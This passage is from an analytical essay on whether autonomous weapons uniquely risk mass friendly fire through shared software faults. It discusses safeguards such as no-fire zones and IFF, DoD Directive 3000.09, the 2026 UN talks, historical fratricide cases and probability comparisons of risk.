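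A no-fire zone is an area where a weapon is not allowed to attack, such as the surroundings of a friendly headquarters or a hospital. In the example, zones around 80% of the friendly vehicles would save almost 400 of them, even if nobody noticed the fault. This makes the zones one of the better safeguards against mistaken recognition. They fail if the positions are out of date, and moving friendly columns are the hardest to cover. They also protect any enemy vehicle inside them. And if each drone carries a map of the zones, the enemy may learn from a captured drone where friendly units are, especially if the data is unencrypted, as it was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

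IFF can protect moving vehicles because each one sends its own reply, but a vehicle that doesn't reply may still be friendly. Suppose an area contains 100 friendly and ten hostile vehicles, and 95% of the friendly ones reply correctly. Five of the 15 silent vehicles are then friendly, so a weapon that treats silence as proof of hostility would be wrong about a third of them. Fitting IFF equipment to every truck would also be expensive, and a transmission can help an enemy find the truck.

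Software that is slow to classify anything as hostile more often mistakes an enemy for a friend. In January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Early reports said the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Other early accounts suggested it flew too low for them to detect, so it isn't clear that identification failed.

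When caution stops a weapon from attacking a real enemy, the harm depends on the weapon. The army loses one attack if a loitering munition doesn't strike an enemy truck, but people at a base may die if an air defence system doesn't shoot down an enemy drone. The case for strict limits is therefore stronger for weapons that search for targets than for those that protect people from incoming fire.

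An army can combine these safeguards, but some depend on the same equipment. If an area limit, a no-fire zone and IFF each independently miss 10% of wrongful attacks, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If a navigation error defeats both the area limit and the no-fire zone, only IFF is left, and one in ten gets past.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and several of its technical requirements match the safeguards above:

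- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator.
- Developers must test it realistically, including against an enemy who adapts, and analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges in use.
- They must test changes to the software to make sure that safety features still work.
- Before fielding, a monitoring system must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could lead to failure.
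- Developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, but commanders need approval to modify them to work autonomously. That rule covers drones that are semi-autonomous only because of company policy or operating procedure.

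The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, but it makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

It also doesn't explicitly require reviewers to consider many copies failing together. They could do so, because the standard of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and those are larger for a fleet. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, but the list doesn't include fleet size. An army could apparently get approval for 100 drones and later buy 10,000 without another review, although the larger fleet could do 100 times as much damage.

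### Pressure to field weapons faster

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. There appears to be no public report of a new version by early December.

In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might want to cause such an accident, because an allied country might close its bases or airspace to American forces if an American weapon killed people there. An enemy could then gain more from tricking one badly tested weapon than from destroying it.

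Outsiders can't easily judge how well the current rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress passed a provision on notification of waivers in December 2025, before the White House ordered the update, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

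A congressional watchdog reviewed ten military AI projects in a report published in October 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The review also measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from the directive. Still, an army that does not monitor its weapons in use will probably learn of changes such as new cage armour from the first mistaken attacks.

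Pentagon software rules from September 2026 require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. They also require a record of the AI models and significant datasets behind each program, which could help investigators find other weapons with the same fault. But the rules make reusing existing software the default. Reuse saves money, and widely used code has often been tested more, but it also puts any remaining fault into more weapons.

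The second policy speeds up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. That is reasonable given attacks like the one on Tower 22. But separate reviews by the Army and the Navy might have caught different faults, and a fault that a single review misses can reach both services.

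### What countries agreed at the UN

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The convention's group of experts on these weapons adopted a report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report is non-binding and contains possible elements for a future agreement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

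*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS, listed many of the safeguards engineers would recommend. States were to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and "the number of engagements" the weapons could undertake autonomously. They were also to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapons in time, or that the weapons would destroy or deactivate themselves. A weapon was not to change its mission significantly, including through learning during use, without a person's involvement. The draft also called for measures against automation bias, and for clear displays and training to reduce unintended engagements.

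The version adopted in September was weaker. It still affirms the need for human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final changes removed references to design and development, and to predictability and reliability. Those parts are the most relevant to a shared fault, which developers usually create long before anyone launches a weapon. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States. Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, the group's chairman said the text still included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Neither his summary nor Human Rights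 Watch's mentions whether the limit on the number of engagements survived.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

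A binding version of the text might still do little to prevent mass fratricide, because the text is based on the law of war, which mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting. An accidental attack on one's own soldiers does not usually break that law. Friendly forces would benefit indirectly, because a weapon confined to a small area for a short time endangers fewer people overall.

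In the GGE on LAWS draft, the clause limiting the number of engagements comes closest to addressing many copies of a weapon failing together. Its effect would depend on whether states applied the limit to a whole operation or to each weapon. A limit on the whole operation would cap the harm from a shared fault. But if each weapon were allowed one engagement, 1,000 single-use drones could all attack the wrong vehicles without any of them exceeding the limit. The experts could settle this by adding a sentence during the next two years, though any member state could block it.

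## Whether the risk is peculiar to fully autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva are drafting limits for autonomous weapons alone. That focus makes sense as a way to prevent mass fratricide only if these weapons pose a danger that others don't. Soldiers were killing their own side by mistake long before software could pick a target, and many missiles aimed by people also run identical code to one another.

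The main argument that the danger is distinctive comes from Scharre. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of a weapon share their faults.
2. People err in different ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.
3. If a person has to approve each attack, one wrongful attack does not automatically lead to the next.
4. Full autonomy removes that separation.
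5. Autonomous weapons can therefore fail on a scale that equivalent semi-autonomous weapons cannot, even if they err less often.

"Equivalent" systems should differ only in their degree of autonomy, as his four radar-hunting weapons do. He considers the higher damage potential "intrinsic to the nature of an autonomous weapon system", but he does not claim that every autonomous weapon is more dangerous than every semi-autonomous one.

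Dawes (2021), who studies human rights, compares human error to mailing a letter and algorithmic error to tweeting in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*. A soldier's misjudgement usually affects one place, whereas a single targeting algorithm might run on weapons across a continent. Dawes adds that software need not be defective to make such errors. He gives the example of a neural network for hospitals in Pittsburgh that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The records it learned from were accurate, but asthmatic patients had done well because doctors gave them more intensive care. Any hospital that relied on the network could have repeated the mistake with one asthmatic patient after another.

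The comparison with a tweet is good on speed and reach, but a general can also send an order to thousands of people at once without any AI. If the order is wrong, the result depends on whether any of them notice and object.

### Shared software in missiles that people aim

The first premise is true of autonomous weapons, but also of others. HARM missiles of the same version share a seeker and software. So do drones with last-mile autonomy, whose pilots choose a target before the software takes over. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. If the tracking software tends to switch to any vehicle that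 crosses the picture, every drone that uses it has that fault.

These drones have little opportunity to do harm with it, though. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and in that time it can stray only to something near the vehicle the pilot chose. The autonomous drone in the earlier example searched 100 square kilometres for an hour.

This reply is weaker when an army fires many missiles at once. Suppose a brigade launches 200 homing missiles within two minutes, each at a tank that a soldier has picked, and a shared fault makes them switch to the nearest other vehicle. If that vehicle is friendly in one case in ten, about 20 missiles hit friendly vehicles. Nobody has time to recognise the first mistake before the last missile is in the air. This would be mass fratricide by semi-autonomous weapons. The toll is much lower than the 497 vehicles that the faulty autonomous fleet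 destroyed, mainly because the soldiers aimed at places where they had found enemy tanks.

### Soldiers who make the same mistake

Friendly fire by people is too common to treat as a minor alternative to machine error. In the 1991 Gulf War, it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or about 24%, and wounded another 72, according to the Pentagon. These casualties came from 28 incidents, including 16 in which ground forces fired on each other and nine in which aircraft attacked ground forces.

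On average, an incident killed 1.25 Americans and wounded 2.6. This fits Scharre's account of human error as frequent but mostly small. But the incidents were somewhat related, because gunners in different units had similar thermal sights, which let them hit a vehicle from farther away than they could reliably identify it.

People have also committed something close to mass fratricide. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 transport aircraft carried American paratroopers over the Allied fleet and beachhead in Sicily, shortly after a German air raid. One gunner opened fire, and others on the ships and ashore joined in. The force lost 23 aircraft, mostly to Allied guns. The raid had given the gunners the same reason to expect enemy aircraft, and each burst of fire seemed to confirm to other gunners that the transports were hostile.

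Sicily is a counter-example to the second premise, but the gunners there were all near the same beaches and could see and hear each other shooting. Gunners a few hundred kilometres away, who had not just come under attack, would have had much less reason to make the same mistake. A software fault can misdirect two drones at opposite ends of a front, without any contact between them, if both meet the new cage armour.

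False intelligence can spread farther than panic. If headquarters reports an enemy column on a road that a friendly column is using, every unit in range may attack it. But such reports have to pass through people, and some of them may notice the error, for example by recognising the coordinates of their own base.

The second premise therefore holds as a comparison between people and identical programs. People's mistakes vary more, as tests with image networks also suggest, but hundreds of people in the same situation can still make the same mistake.

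### Three aircraft and one mistake

The best-documented multiple loss of the past three years also tests the third premise. Three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran. In its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the loss to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected safely. Jennings (2026) called the incident a "massed friendly fire incident" in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*.

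Early reports pointed to missiles fired from the ground. Suspicion then moved to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a single pilot fired three missiles. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and a source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge.

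The cause of the three F-15E losses is uncertain. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) lists poor communication with ground controllers and an IFF fault among the possible explanations. Air Data News reported that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had publicly confirmed which weapon was involved. By September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire (Valduga 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

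If the Journal's sources are right, a person decided on every shot and one mistake still led to three losses. If the pilot had a 1% chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft, and the three judgements were independent, the chance of getting all three wrong would have been one in a million. It is much more likely that the pilot made a single misjudgement, mistaking the whole formation for hostile aircraft.

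Other cases follow the same pattern. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots each shot down an American Black Hawk helicopter over Iraq, and the second pilot did not correct the first pilot's mistake. In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other.

Requiring a person to approve each attack can therefore stop an error from repeating only if the person learns something new between attacks. An operator who sees only the machine's display may learn very little. The Patriot crew that approved the attack on the Tornado had nothing on its screen to suggest an error, and looking again at the same label would not have helped.

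Scharre argues that operators can be useful even if they fail to prevent the first mistake. He distinguishes three roles for a person: the essential operator makes the weapon work, for example by steering it; the moral agent judges whether an attack is justified; and the fail-safe stops the weapon when something goes wrong. Software may take over the first role completely and leave the other two to people. A fail-safe may not know about a fault until the weapon has hit something friendly, but can still prevent further attacks.

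A simple calculation shows how much this depends on news of the first mistake. Suppose a fault keeps submitting friendly vehicles as targets and an operator keeps approving them. If each wrongful attack has a one in five chance of coming to light before the next approval, then:

average wrongful attacks before discovery = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

Suppose 50 operators each work alone. If none of them warns the others after discovering a mistake, they make an average of 250 wrongful attacks in total. If the first discovery stops everyone, the total is about 50, because at least one of their first 50 mistakes will almost certainly be discovered. A semi-autonomous force with uncritical operators and poor communications could therefore lose hundreds of vehicles to one fault.

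Operators also need enough time to contribute. Scharre's model for combining people and machines is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. He wrote in 2016 that such teams beat people or programs alone, but that in fast games, with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might even introduce errors. He expected the time a person needs to contribute to increase as computers improved, and in chess it has.

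A person may remain useful for longer in war than in chess. The rules of chess never change, whereas brigades weld new armour onto their vehicles, and software trained on old pictures is weakest at handling that kind of novelty. But if an operator has ten seconds and a blurred image, the third premise is true formally but not in practice.

### What full autonomy takes away

A person still has to launch a fully autonomous weapon. If a crew launches one single-use Harpy and waits to learn what it hit before launching another, they can intervene between one attack and the next. Autonomy removes that opportunity only between attacks by weapons that are already in the air.

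Lewis (2018) makes a broader objection in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He thinks the debate pays too much attention to the moment when someone pulls the trigger. He wrote that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon", in the sense that planning, rules of engagement, training, testing and legal review all shape an attack long before that moment.

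His evidence is from Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force tried to reduce civilian casualties. Planners worked out what normal daily life looked like in an area, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake it for enemy activity. They also positioned troops and snipers in advance, which reduced the need for artillery and air strikes. Soldiers had to make fewer decisions under pressure, and the force caused fewer civilian casualties.

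This is good evidence that controls before an attack can prevent mistakes. But they do not replace the separation Scharre describes, because a single plan applies to the whole fleet. If the planners don't know about the cage armour, every weapon they send out might attack it.

The improvement in Afghanistan also took time. Analysts studied several hundred incidents, found what they had in common and recommended changes, then returned to check whether the changes had worked. An army can't do that during a failure that destroys half its vehicles in six minutes. Lewis notes that people usually correct misunderstandings by continuing to talk, and that they may not be able to do so with a weapon operating out of contact. The fourth premise therefore holds only for weapons that nobody can recall or correct after launch.

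### Whether armies would take the risk

None of the premises is about how likely mass fratricide is. An army might seem unlikely to risk it, because the victims would be its own soldiers. Armies have a stronger incentive to avoid it than to avoid most harms to civilians, since a commander whose drones attack friendly vehicles may also lose the battle.

Scharre accepts much of this. In a later article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), he writes that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want reliable weapons but also accept accidents as part of the job. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32% of deaths in the armed forces in those years.

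His example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. Slow procurement does not prevent haste either, since the F-35 took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

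The Osprey is only partial evidence about mass fratricide. Its crashes happened one at a time, so the military could investigate each before deciding whether to continue. An army that tolerates such accidents might still refuse a weapon that could destroy one of its own brigades.

It would first have to recognise the danger, and organisations can be badly wrong about rare disasters. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as one in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the life of the programme.

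The incentive to avoid fratricide will probably keep armies from fielding weapons that often attack their own side in tests. It offers much less protection against a weapon with a good record and a rare shared fault, because officials may believe the weapon is safe. Competition makes this worse, particularly in wartime, when delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths.

### What the CNA report judged to be a low risk

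People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to Lewis's main conclusion, that the operational risk from commonly voiced fears is low. He meant the risk of outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide. He had examined four fears:

- AI will destroy the world.
- Weapons that choose targets are already unlawful because they offend the public conscience.
- Nobody will be accountable for what the weapons do.
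- The weapons cannot tell lawful targets from people and objects that the law protects.

Lewis thought the first of these assumed a general AI that could reason across many subjects as people do, which he considered distant, if possible at all. He answered the others largely by pointing to the commanders, rules and reviews around each weapon. In his view, a weapon that could recognise its targets in only one setting should be used only there.

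The list doesn't include a single fault shared by many copies of a weapon, so the conclusion doesn't settle how serious that danger is. In the same report, Lewis names fratricide among the "serious and immediate risks" of military AI. He also warns that autonomous weapons may lack an operator who can intervene when a problem occurs, and that ordinary tests work better for software with fixed rules than for software that learns.

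He illustrates his worry about misplaced attention with the oil company BP. Its chief executive promised in 2007 to make safety his top priority, and new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded. A shared software fault could likewise be overlooked while attention goes to smaller risks.

Parts of Lewis's report are out of date. He wrote in 2018 that no weapon had yet met the conditions for the Pentagon's special review of autonomous weapons. Since then, autonomous drones have reportedly killed people near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's own tests in Crimea targeted fuel depots and military equipment, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. Lewis also quoted an estimate that general AI was 50 to 250 years away, which now looks far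 too long. His argument about shared faults doesn't depend on general AI, though, because it applies even to weapons that use a cheap image network.

In other ways, events have supported him. The publicly known cases of multiple losses to friendly fire since 2018 resulted from human decisions. Most single losses seem to have as well, though CENTCOM has not given details of the latest, the downing of an American F-16 by friendly fire near Iran on 4 December 2026 (Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*, 2026). Autonomous weapons have had far fewer opportunities to make such mistakes, so this record is little evidence of whether they or people would do better in the same battle.

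### The case that autonomy could reduce friendly fire

Lewis also thinks AI could make war safer. Misidentification is a major cause of civilian casualties, and software might correct some of it by checking more data than a tired soldier can. He borrows a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. An army could apply the same standard to the risk a machine poses to its own troops.

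The argument is plausible for friendly fire. A crewless drone can hold its fire until the target's identity is more certain, because waiting puts no pilot in danger. It would not have been nervous after the drone strike in Kuwait. If better identification had prevented half of the friendly-fire deaths in 1991, 17 or 18 more Americans would have survived.

However, Lewis describes only possibilities and reports no measured reduction in fratricide. One of his own findings is a reason not to assume that newer technology makes fewer errors. Studies of operations in Afghanistan found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, which surprised the people who ran the operations. Those drones had human pilots on the ground, so the finding is not evidence about autonomous targeting.

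If autonomy did reduce the average, it might do so by preventing many small mistakes while adding a small chance of an enormous one, and the average alone can't show that added risk.

### Two forces with the same average

Suppose two brigades have 500 vehicles each and replace their losses between battles. In Brigade A, soldiers approve every attack, and the number of vehicles lost to friendly fire follows a Poisson distribution with an average of three per battle. Brigade B uses autonomous drones that never make ordinary mistakes, but in one battle out of 100 a shared fault causes them to destroy 300 of the brigade's own vehicles. Its average loss is also three vehicles per battle (300 × 0.01).

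Each brigade's expected loss over 20 battles is 60 vehicles. Brigade A will almost certainly lose between 40 and 80. Brigade B has an 82% chance of losing none and an 18% chance of losing at least 300.

A commander's choice should depend on how many vehicles the brigade can lose in a battle and still win.

| Loss that would cost the brigade the battle | Chance for Brigade A | Chance for Brigade B |
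|---|---|---|
| 3 or more vehicles | 58% | 1% |
| 8 or more vehicles | 1.2% | 1% |
| 11 or more vehicles | 0.03% | 1% |

A commander who needs nearly every vehicle, perhaps for a single assault against an equal enemy, has good reason to prefer Brigade B, because it will almost always arrive at full strength. In a war of only two battles, it has a 98% chance of losing nothing to its own side.

A commander with reserves would probably prefer Brigade A. Losing three vehicles is a tragedy for their crews, but the brigade can replace the vehicles and learn from each incident. Losing 300 could leave a gap in the front, and the enemy might break through and destroy other units. Soldiers who saw it happen might also refuse to fight alongside the drones again.

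The choice is different for a government with ten brigades. If they all resemble Brigade A, good days in one brigade tend to offset unusually bad days in another. If they resemble Brigade B and use the same drones, a single trigger could affect all of them on the same day and destroy 3,000 vehicles, so dividing the drones among more brigades doesn't spread the risk.

The example also assumes commanders have information that real commanders wouldn't. They could estimate Brigade A's average from its record fairly quickly. Brigade B would have a 37% chance of fighting 100 battles without a disaster, and it would look like the safer force throughout.

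If the disaster happened only once in 200 battles, Brigade B would lose an average of 1.5 vehicles per battle, half as many as Brigade A. A commander with reserves might still reject Brigade B. The last part of Scharre's conclusion can therefore be true, because weapons that err less often, and even cause fewer losses on average, can carry a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Which version of the claim survives

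People can cause mass fratricide, as the gunners at Sicily did, and so could weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen, as in the example of the 200 missiles. Both examples count against the strongest form of the claim, which is that autonomous weapons bring a different kind of danger. Scharre leans towards this view when he calls their risk "qualitatively different".

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons make accidents more dangerous because they can do so much more harm, not because they fail in new ways. Treating the difference as one of degree is closer to the truth, but it holds reliably only between weapons that are otherwise alike. For example, a small batch of autonomous drones can be less dangerous than a large salvo of semi-autonomous missiles.

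The most important factor is the number of attacks that can no longer be prevented by the time someone learns of the first mistake. The next table gives the largest possible number for each of four ways of using weapons.

| Way of using the weapons | Wrongful attacks possible before news of the first can stop the rest |
|---|---|
| One operator approves one attack at a time and checks each result | 1 |
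| The army launches 1,000 autonomous single-use drones in batches of 50 and checks each batch | 50 |
| Soldiers aim 200 semi-autonomous missiles and fire them in one salvo | 200 |
| The army launches 1,000 autonomous single-use drones together, without a link | 1,000 |

The risk therefore depends on how the weapons are designed and used. Full autonomy is neither necessary for mass fratricide nor enough to cause it. But it makes the kind of use described in the last row of the table much easier, because an army no longer needs an operator for every few drones or a radio link to each one. Armies want autonomous weapons largely for these reasons, so the most dangerous way of using them is also one of the most attractive.
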